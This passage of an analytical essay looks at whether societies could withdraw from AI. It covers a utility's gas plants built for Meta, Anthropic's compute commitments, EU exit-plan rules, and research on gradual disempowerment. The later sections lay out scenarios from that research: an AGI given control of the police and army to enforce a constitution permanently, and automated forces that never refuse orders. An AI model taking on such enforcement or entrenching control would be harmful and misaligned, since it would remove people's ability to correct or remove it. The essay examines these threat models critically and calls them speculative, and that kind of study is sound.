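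Entergy's contract with Meta lasts 15 years, roughly half the average life of a gas turbine, as Muller (2025) reported in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project*. Two of the three gas plants should open in late 2028 and the third by the end of 2029. If the contract runs from those dates, it will end in 2043 or 2044, but the plants could run until 2058 or 2059.

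Entergy has since applied to build seven more plants of the same size. A Meta subsidiary would cover all their costs for 20 years, according to Straight Arrow News' *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas plants*. The application puts the cost of the seven plants at more than $16 billion, and of the whole project, including power lines and other equipment, at more than $21 billion, according to WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026). The commission is due to vote on 16 December 2026, but local groups have asked a judge to stop it, according to Hawkins's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026).

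| | Three approved plants | Seven proposed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Cost | Over $3bn | Over $16bn |
| Length of contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Assumed plant life | 30 years | 30 years |
| Life left when the contract ends | 15 years | 10 years |
| Cost not yet recovered, if spread evenly over the plant's life | $1.5bn | $5.3bn |

The bottom row adds up to almost $7 billion, but nobody may end up owing that much. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, said Meta was covering the whole cost of the first three plants. If Meta pays off the construction within 15 years, Louisiana will have three debt-free power plants with half their life left. If Entergy instead recovers the cost over the plants' full life, half of it will still be unpaid when Meta is free to leave.

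Entergy's other customers or its shareholders would then have to pay, and the commission would probably decide which. Logan Burke, who runs a consumer group called the Alliance for Affordable Energy, said the commission had not historically forced Entergy to absorb such losses. Entergy has claimed the right to change its contract with Meta without the commission's permission. Sisung thought it possible but unlikely that customers would have to pay.

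Entergy could also sell the power to other customers, since the plants will connect to the wider grid, but finding enough buyers could take a long time. All ten plants would add more than 30 per cent to Louisiana's generating capacity (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). If the rest of the state's need for capacity grew by 2 per cent a year and Entergy built nothing else, it would take about 13 years to use the added capacity. Entergy could shorten the wait by closing older plants.

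Entergy expects the seven-plant agreement to benefit its customers by about $2.65 billion over two decades, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*. Straight Arrow News could not establish how Entergy calculated its savings figure. It is also hard for outsiders to judge how likely Meta is to renew its contracts. In August 2026 the commission voted 3–1 against a judge's recommendation to make figures on jobs and power demand available by subpoena, McEwen (2026) reported in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*.

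### What carries over from carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh coined the term carbon lock-in in his 1999 doctoral thesis. He argued that industrial economies depend on fossil fuels because the technologies and the institutions around them developed together. Power and transport networks have increasing returns, and people arrange their lives around them, as they did around cars. Governments then regulate and help manage the networks, which makes them more permanent. Cleaner technologies can therefore spread slowly even when they are affordable.

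The part about institutions applies well to AI. In Louisiana, a utility, a regulator and the state's economic development agency have built plans around one data centre. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes more capable AI possible, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. Herrera warns that governments may respond too slowly to influence this process before it locks in. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether that has happened.

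The physical part applies less well to AI. A gas plant must burn gas to be worth anything to its owner, but its electricity can be used for other things besides AI. If Meta left, Entergy would have good reason to keep the plants running for other customers. Louisiana already gets 75 per cent of its electricity from gas, and Jackson Voss of the Alliance for Affordable Energy said the new plants would lock the state into even more dependence on it. The plants would probably tie Louisiana to gas more firmly than to AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) also identifies path dependence as one of the ways AI can increase environmental harm.

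### Anthropic's $895 billion

Some contracts behind AI last far longer than the chips. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate, so the commitments equal about 13 years' revenue.

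Anthropic's commitments are less rigid than the $895.4 billion total suggests. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Only $69.8 billion is due in the first 12 months. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in a single quarter, so it could plausibly earn enough to pay, but it would struggle if a new law shrank its business.

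Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses their computers, with some exceptions. Suppose it has agreed to pay $100 million for capacity that turns out to bring in only $60 million. It would cancel if it could, but because it owes the $100 million either way, it loses $40 million by using the computers and $100 million by leaving them idle, so it keeps using them.

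Such a contract gives Anthropic a good reason to oppose restrictions, but it is a much weaker reason for a government to avoid them. If a restriction left the computers idle, Anthropic would still pay Google or Amazon the $100 million. That payment only transfers money between companies, so the switching cost for society as a whole should include the value of the lost service but not the payment.

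Anthropic had an ordinary business reason to commit itself so far ahead. Demand exceeded the capacity it had reserved, and it had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The company says short-term computing costs significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Following Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions would therefore have been expensive.

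Suppliers and banks share the risk. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the lenders' recovery up to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

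The resale price of the chips matters a great deal. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said that these chips, which Broadcom makes to Google's design, are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom may also accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments. Broadcom would then be lending Anthropic the money to pay for Broadcom's own chips.

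### Who has a stake in continued use

Such deals help explain why the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank expected the companies building the largest data centres to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) estimates that this is about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially sound companies.

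Lenders want borrowers to keep earning enough to repay them. A large new customer gives utilities a reason to build, and Entergy's share price rose 7 per cent on the day it announced the seven plants. Governments gain investment and jobs. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state of the art generation facilities* promises "billions in capital investment" and lasting value for local communities.

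Pension savers may not know that they have a stake in AI companies. Falling share prices reduce the value of pension funds, according to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. If AI companies made up 30 per cent of a £100,000 pension and a new law halved their value, the saver would lose £15,000. A finance minister would also have to consider the wider economy. In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could take up to 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*.

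A restriction would therefore impose immediate losses on people with easy access to politicians, while many of its benefits might come later and go to people who never know they were at risk. A minister with the short horizon that Pierson described could reasonably fear blame for a fall in pensions this year and expect little credit for preventing a disaster.

Louisiana offers some evidence that such interests affect decisions. The commission sped up its approval of the first three plants after Entergy argued that delay might send Meta to another state, according to Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tracked changes* that an Entergy vice-president twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. But the commission was deciding what to build, not whether to restrict AI, so the case shows how a utility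 can influence its regulator and only suggests what might happen if a government tried to limit AI.

In other places, the same investments have increased demand for restrictions. American bans and pauses on data centres rose from about 20 in December 2025 to more than 500 by October 2026, according to Kollmann's *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*. People who live near a data centre bear its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, while most of its lenders and shareholders live elsewhere.

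Limits on building do not always hurt the owners of existing data centres. The day after the Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, Amazon's and Microsoft's shares each rose about 6 per cent because investors thought a slowdown in construction would make existing data centres more valuable. Amazon's shares fell the next day. A company with plenty of computers may welcome a law that stops its rivals building more, though it would still oppose one that limited the use of AI.

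### Did the autumn sell-off stop the building?

If falling share prices alone can shrink the industry, the investment in it is less of an obstacle to removing AI systems than it looks. AI shares fell in October 2026 and again after the elections of 3 November. On 5 November an index of American-listed chipmakers dropped by 10.2 per cent.

The four largest companies had barely changed their spending plans by the end of October. Their combined forecast was $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, still expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. These forecasts came before the worst day of the sell-off, so they cannot show how the companies responded to it.

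The companies have also become more vulnerable to changes in investors' confidence. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. A company whose share price falls must sell more shares to raise the same amount.

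Smaller companies were already in trouble. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 23.6 per cent in one week in October, and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices, as 정 (2026) reported in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. After the November fall, Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says "SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders"* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI was discussing changes to its capacity plans for 2027 and that Microsoft was winding down a deal to rent computers from Oracle. These reports are second-hand and don't give the size of any cut.

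Far more projects had run into trouble for other reasons. Local opposition stopped or delayed American data centres worth nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, before the sell-off, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time. Investors' fear that the Democrats would limit construction also helped cause the November fall. Any later cuts will therefore be poor evidence of how markets behave when nobody is threatening to restrict AI.

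Less building would not necessarily mean less AI, either. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and goes bankrupt, and its lenders sell the site for $300 million. The buyer needs to earn a return on only $300 million, so it can charge customers less than the first owner did, and they may use more AI than before. The lenders have lost $700 million, but the computers are still running. A lasting decline would come a few years later if nobody is willing to pay for new chips when the old ones wear out.

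## European rules that require an exit plan

The Pentagon worked out how to replace Claude only after it had ordered the model's removal. Two European laws require some of that work in advance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. The Data Act's rules on switching between cloud providers, which rent out computing or software over the internet, have applied since September 2025. Both laws are meant to keep the switching cost low in case a customer later wants to leave. Unlike the EU's proposed phase-out of high-risk telephone suppliers, neither orders anyone to remove a system.

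### What DORA asks of a bank

DORA's exit rules cover computing services that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm or interrupt its services. Before a firm signs a contract for such a service, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that supplier for other critical work. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it doesn't have to choose any of them.

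Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy that lets it end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching other regulations or giving its clients a worse service. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It must also document the plan, test it "sufficiently" and review it periodically. Under Article 30, the contract must oblige the supplier to keep the service running for an "adequate" transition period. The law sets no minimum number of tests or minimum length for the transition.

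These rules almost certainly cover hosted AI models. The law's preamble, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), calls for a broad reading of computing services and excludes only traditional telephone lines.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide in July 2025 to how it interprets DORA for cloud services (ECB, 2025). Under the guide, a bank should write its exit plan before the system goes live. The plan should list the main milestones, the tasks and skills required, and rough estimates of time and cost. Someone who did not write the plan should check that it is feasible. Staff should at least do an in-depth "desktop review", working through the plan on paper, and should periodically test the most critical steps. The guide is not binding, and a bank could follow it for years without ever moving a whole system.

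### Changing provider under the Data Act

The Data Act protects customers in every industry and puts most of the duties on the supplier. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a supplier can require at most two months' notice. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the switch and must keep the old service running in the meantime. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the supplier must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and can take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate, and has at least 30 days after the transition ends to retrieve its data.

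Suppliers may charge only what a switch costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that other expenses will remain. A customer may still owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, pay two suppliers during the changeover, and need engineers to rebuild any feature that the new service lacks. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* reports that OVHcloud, a cloud company that stands to gain when customers leave its bigger rivals, also points to data in proprietary formats and teams trained on a single system.

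The ban on switching charges does not cover services that are mostly custom-built for one customer. These are often the hardest to leave, as the Post Office found with Horizon. Any supplier can also refuse to hand over trade secrets.

The exception may grow under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. For contracts signed by 12 September 2025, it would free suppliers of customised services, and smaller suppliers of any service, from most of the switching rules until the contract expires. They would still be banned from charging customers to switch. Two committees of the European Parliament want to delete these exemptions because they fear that suppliers will relabel standard services as custom-made, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but negotiations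 cannot start until the Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Industry groups do not expect that before early 2027, so the original rules still apply.

It is less clear whether the Data Act covers hosted AI models. The lawyer Ian Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that this depends on how the supplier sells the model. A company that calls a model through an API and pays by usage is in effect buying computing power, so the switching rules should apply. They probably do not apply to an ordinary consumer chatbot. The Commission's guidance excludes music streaming because the customer is paying for music, and by the same reasoning a chatbot's user is paying for answers. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could rule differently. Even where the act applies,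 Gauci finds nothing in it that would give a customer the model's weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 mortgage applications a week. One hosted model reads the payslips and bank statements and flags a fifth of the applications for a person to check. Each check takes half an hour, so the work occupies five employees for 40 hours a week each. The bank now wants to move to another supplier's model. These figures are invented.

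| What the bank must move or redo | Time | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data, including stored documents and settings | 2 weeks | The Data Act obliges the old supplier to export the data and help with the move |
| Prompts, and connections to the bank's own software | 6 weeks | The Data Act requires open interfaces, but the bank does the rewriting |
| Tests of the new model on old applications | 6 weeks | DORA requires a tested exit plan but sets no standard for the new model's accuracy |
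| Approvals from the bank's risk, legal and data protection staff | 6 weeks | DORA requires a risk assessment before the new contract, with no time limit |
| Staff, who must learn what mistakes the new model tends to make | 2 weeks | The ECB's guide advises checking that staff can carry out the exit |

These tasks take 22 weeks if done one after another. Two months' notice and a 30-day transition come to about 13 weeks, so the bank would have to start work nine weeks before giving notice or use its right to extend the transition. If it had paid the old supplier to train the model further on the bank's documents, it would also have to repeat that training, because it could not take the model's weights.

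The Data Act helps most with exporting data, which takes two of the 22 weeks. The end of switching charges will save this bank little. If each application takes up 10 megabytes, five years of applications come to 5,200 gigabytes, which would cost €416 to export at 8 cents a gigabyte. A customer with a far larger archive would save much more.

The exit plan DORA requires could save the bank more time, if the bank takes it seriously. If the bank has already approved a second model and keeps prompts and tests ready for it, switching takes only five weeks: two to move the data, one for a final test and two to prepare staff.

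### The banks' objection

The ECB counted 696 comments from 26 respondents on a draft of its guide, and many of the comments objected that the draft was too demanding. The European Banking Federation objected mainly to a passage about leaving a supplier under stress or without the supplier's cooperation. It argued that a bank has to recover from an outage within hours, but an exit takes months. Exiting that fast, it said, would require running parallel systems on different infrastructure, which would double the cost.

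The ECB replied in its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* that banks should prepare for an exit under stress by having a continuity policy and ensuring they can access their data. It added that its good practices were only recommendations. The final guide no longer has a separate section on such exits, so the ECB seems to have partly accepted the banks' objections. It also agreed with an Irish banking group that a bank could hire outside help for an exit instead of keeping the extra staff on its payroll.

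The federation was right that a bank could not run two copies of everything, but its objection is weaker for hosted models. Suppliers usually charge for these by use, so keeping one on standby costs very little. Suppose the bank in the example pays €400,000 a year to process 104,000 applications. Testing a second model on 2,000 old applications every quarter would add about €31,000 a year at the same price per application. The staff time to compare the answers and update the prompts might well cost more than that, but the total should still be far below double the original €400,000.

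### Whether the plans work

There is little public evidence on how exit plans perform when a bank has to use one. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and computing weaknesses at 92 per cent of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. "Cyber and computing weaknesses" is too broad a category to show how many banks have an unworkable exit plan.

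Upcoming ECB reviews may provide better evidence. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers and more inspections of how banks manage suppliers, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. Inspectors could most usefully record which banks have moved a critical service, and compare the time and cost with what the plan had predicted. Judging by the Pentagon's seven months, five weeks seems optimistic for a system that many others depend on.

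It is also uncertain how hard the ECB will press for realistic tests. In the feedback statement, the ECB said its list of reasons for ending a contract still included a supplier's failure to carry out test migrations on time, which it had kept to emphasise that it expects tests. The list in the final guide omits this reason, perhaps by oversight.

### When every bank leaves at once

An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if all banks use it in the same week. If four suppliers handled 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of European banks' AI work and the largest one failed, the other three would suddenly have to do two-thirds more work. A bank that has named one of them in its exit plan has no claim on that supplier's computers unless it has paid to reserve them, and a standby model is cheap partly because the bank has not paid for that reservation.

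The ECB says banks' contract records show a threat of growing concentration among a few major providers, especially once it counts subcontractors. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disputes that the market is concentrated and lists more than a dozen competitors. But a competitor is of limited use as an alternative if it rents its computers from the supplier a bank already uses.

DORA deals with this problem partly through supervision. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, based partly on how hard it would be for customers to switch. They published the first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. They can examine a designated supplier's risk management and make recommendations, but each bank remains responsible for keeping its own services running.

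Using several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, gives no protection if they all fail for the same reason. Two companies' models may run in the same data centres, so the ECB recommends backup providers only where the sites do not overlap. Suppliers may also be subject to the same government. The European Commission warned in June, when it proposed a *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), that unilateral decisions in other countries could interrupt services in Europe. The American order against Fable 5 came nine days later, and no transition clause in a European contract was likely to keep the model running. A similar order covering every American supplier would defeat an exit plan that relied on switching from one American model to another, although a bank could still use a European model or run a model with published weights on its own computers.

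### Planning to do without

If no model were available, the bank in the example would need a fallback. Its five employees could check by hand only 400 of the 2,000 applications that arrive each week, so the queue would grow by 1,600 a week. Checking them all would take 25 people. The 22-week plan doesn't provide the other 20 because it covers replacing the model, not withdrawing it without a replacement.

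The European rules leave room for withdrawal but contain little detail about it. DORA requires "contingency measures" that keep the business running, and these could include manual work. The ECB recommends that banks consider an extreme case in which some or all of their cloud services are unavailable. Its guide also includes decommissioning, or permanently taking a system out of service, among the things a transition period should allow. The Data Act lets customers tell a supplier to erase their data instead of moving it. However, the detailed advice is about moving the service elsewhere, and covers matters such as lists of qualified alternative providers and portable software.

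The American standards agency NIST addresses withdrawal more directly in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It advises organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and to decide in advance who is responsible for switching off a system that does not perform as intended. This advice is brief and voluntary, whereas banks are legally required to follow DORA. NIST also sets no timetable and does not explain how an organisation should do the system's work after switching it off.

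A bank could test how well it would manage without its model by having staff check 100 old applications by hand every quarter, with the model's answers hidden. Each test would take only 50 hours, and it would measure the staff's speed and accuracy and give them some practice. Finding 20 more people at short notice who could do the job would be much harder, and the bank might decide to accept fewer mortgage applications until it had a model again.

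## Whether a whole society could reverse its dependence on AI

A single bank that loses its AI model can try to hire more staff. If every bank, hospital and government office in a country gave up AI at once, they would all compete for the same people, and too few people might still know how to do the work. Some researchers go further and argue that a society could become unable to give up AI even if most of its members wanted to.

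A society could keep using AI because stopping would be too difficult (dependence) or because somebody has the power to prevent change (enforcement). Dependence can end when stopping becomes easier, as happened with many railway gauges, but enforcement can continue even then.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a detailed argument about dependence. They begin by asking why governments, markets and cultures serve most people fairly well. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they think a less visible reason matters more. States and firms need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have had to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

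1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most work, including decision-making, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.
2. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them.
3. People also lose their means of correcting those institutions, because a strike or boycott only hurts an organisation that needs workers or customers.
4. Where an institution already profits from something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI helps it to do more of the same.
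5. Failures spread, because money can buy political influence and governments can shape culture.
6. People end up with little influence over what happens to them, and in the worst case cannot even secure food and shelter.

No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and nobody has to make a sudden breakthrough.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have the money to buy it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. An AI that can work that out too leaves people with fewer other tasks to do. Expectations can speed up the change, since a student who thinks AI will soon do a job has little reason to train for it.

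A government's need for taxpayers works in a similar way. Suppose it gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people, and half of them refuse to pay. It loses 40 per cent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies paid most of the tax and people paid only 10 per cent, the same revolt would cost it 5 per cent.

In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief after those communities are gone.

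Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would then rely for their living on a government that no longer depended on them.

Countries that live on income such as oil revenue, known as "rentier states", need their taxpayers less, and their governments can be less answerable to citizens. They are the main real-world evidence offered for the argument that AI could have the same effect. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so it tests only part of the argument. Its example does suggest that a country with strong democratic institutions before AI takes over much of the work may keep them for longer than one that tries to build them afterwards.

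### The point of no return

A government could try to reverse its society's dependence on AI by passing a law requiring firms to employ people again, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people who wanted such a law would no longer have the power to get it passed. Rulers have always had to worry that soldiers and police might refuse orders, or that the public might revolt. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

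Rebuilding would also become more expensive as skills disappeared. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies this to governments that keep moving their experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis. In its simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

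Losing skills and tax leverage makes turning back hard, but a majority willing to accept the hardship could still do it. A new generation of doctors or civil servants could be trained within decades. The claim that a society could *never* turn back depends much more on the automated police, which are a means of enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues present one continuous process, but the evidence for its earlier stages does not show that the last stage will follow.

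### Rulers who never have to change

The philosopher William MacAskill examined enforcement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He points out that defining lock-in as a state with no good way out misses an important case, in which rulers could change society but never choose to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future, previously uncertain, becomes much more certain.

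Their central example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In it, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds automated forces that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As newer systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask the people who wrote the American constitution what they meant.

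He then argues that advanced AI could remove most of the causes that have ended regimes in the past.

| What has ended regimes | How advanced AI might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds do not age, and better medicine might greatly extend human lives |
| Successors want something else | Rulers could choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the people, that come after them |
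| Soldiers and officials rebel | Automated forces obey |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Little remains to invent |
| Foreign rivals interfere | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack |

Rulers would not need all of this at the start. If they can hold power for 10 years, they can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of holding power forever is then about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent and keeps falling towards zero after that. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking quickly, and no past government is known to have managed that.

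This argument is more speculative than the one about dependence. An earlier essay on the blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of its case and called its treatment "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much more detail, but its plan needs an AGI that keeps to its purpose for centuries, which no developer can yet promise. Even if the AGI failed to do so, people might not be freed, since an AGI that had misunderstood its constitution could enforce the wrong one just as firmly. MacAskill says he is not confident that any of this will happen.

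If AI enforced a society's rules, the removal test would no longer predict what that society does. Even if everyone knew that withdrawing AI would do far more good than harm, they would first have to disarm the AI enforcing the rules.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual story told by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out politics because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The hundreds of local bans on American data centres fit the same pattern, though they restrict the building of data centres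 rather than the use of AI.

He also expects countries to diverge. Europe has strong labour protection, the Chinese Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate, and the United States has regulated AI lightly. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. People who expect AI to disempower them may also act before it is powerful enough to do so. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". The original prediction could then prove false because it alarmed people into preventing the outcome.

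Jedlička overstates one point, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural resistance, and they say that people can still intervene. They doubt that resistance will be strong enough or come soon enough, and Jedlička's examples don't settle whether it will. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the machines stayed. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios needed scripts from them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage.

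Jedlička also concedes that a society may not escape a technological trap just because past societies did, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less plausible, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the opposition would win, and he does not estimate the odds.

### Why each country might wait for the others

Even a public that wanted to give up AI might hesitate if other countries kept it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back on AI, the most powerful economies could become those whose people have the least influence.

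Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and the one with AI grows by 5 per cent a year while the one without it grows by 2 per cent. After 30 years the first economy is about 2.4 times as large as the second, but the second has still grown by 81 per cent. Its people could live well, so if they say they need AI, they probably mean they fear a stronger rival. A country that already relied on AI would also have to cope with the immediate loss of AI services.

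The problem can arise without any military threat. Suppose AI is worth 4 points a year to a country that keeps it, but does 3 points of harm to that country and 3 to its neighbour, for example by making cyberattacks easier everywhere. The first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's.

| | B keeps AI | B withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps AI | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| A withdraws it | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

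A and B each choose whether to keep AI or withdraw from it, and they face the same payoffs. If B keeps AI, A gets −2 by keeping it and −3 by withdrawing. If B withdraws, A gets 1 by keeping AI and 0 by withdrawing. Each is better off keeping AI whatever the other does, so both keep it and get −2, though both would get 0 if they both withdrew. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies in the same position, each unable to slow down alone.

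The result depends on who suffers the harm. If all 6 points fell on the country using the AI, that country would lose more than it gained and would withdraw on its own. Much of the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as citizens losing influence over their own government, is domestic in this way. If withdrawing alone also meant losing 3 points of security, each country would keep AI while the other did, but would willingly give it up if the other did too, provided it wanted safety rather than an advantage. Reassuring each country that the other would withdraw would then matter more than threatening to punish it for keeping AI.

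In the harder case shown in the table, an agreement has to ensure that cheating would leave a country worse off. A country that secretly keeps AI after the other has withdrawn gains 1 point a year. If cheats who are caught lose 5 points, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the yearly chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. Few institutions could impose such a penalty on a great power, but the other country can threaten to bring back its own AI. The cheat would then get −2 a year instead of 0. For a country that looks ten years ahead, cheating is worthwhile only if its rival needs more than about six years and eight months to notice and restart. An agreement to withdraw is therefore more stable if both sides could return to AI quickly, and dismantling AI permanently would make it less stable.

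Inspectors would also need something they could check. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power, but an existing model can run on far less equipment, and anyone who has its weights can copy them. Forethought's essay suggests that two countries could one day have AGI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. That might solve the problem of trust, but AGI enforcement could make a mistake in the treaty very hard to correct, so a treaty with an end date would be safer than a permanent one.

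### Halting new models and removing old ones

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for a different kind of restraint, asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the call had more than 1,300 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic had since taken steps to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose limits that no company could safely adopt alone.

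Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies' systems and having the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his proposals. Amodei also warned against going too slowly, in case "the wrong people" ended up in charge of the technology.

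Proposals to halt AI development concern new models. Suppose AI in use today is worth $100 billion a year to a country and the next generation would add $20 billion. A halt gives up the $20 billion, which nobody has yet built a business around, while removing existing models gives up the $100 billion and makes their users pay to switch to something else. A halt is also easier to verify than removal, as long as training an advanced model requires an unusually large data centre.

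However, a halt would not stop dependence from growing. Offices could keep building their work around existing models for years, and the $100 billion might become $150 billion without any new ones. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on further breakthroughs, so a halt would only partly answer it. A halt would still limit how many kinds of work AI could take over and give schools, employers and governments time to decide which skills to keep.

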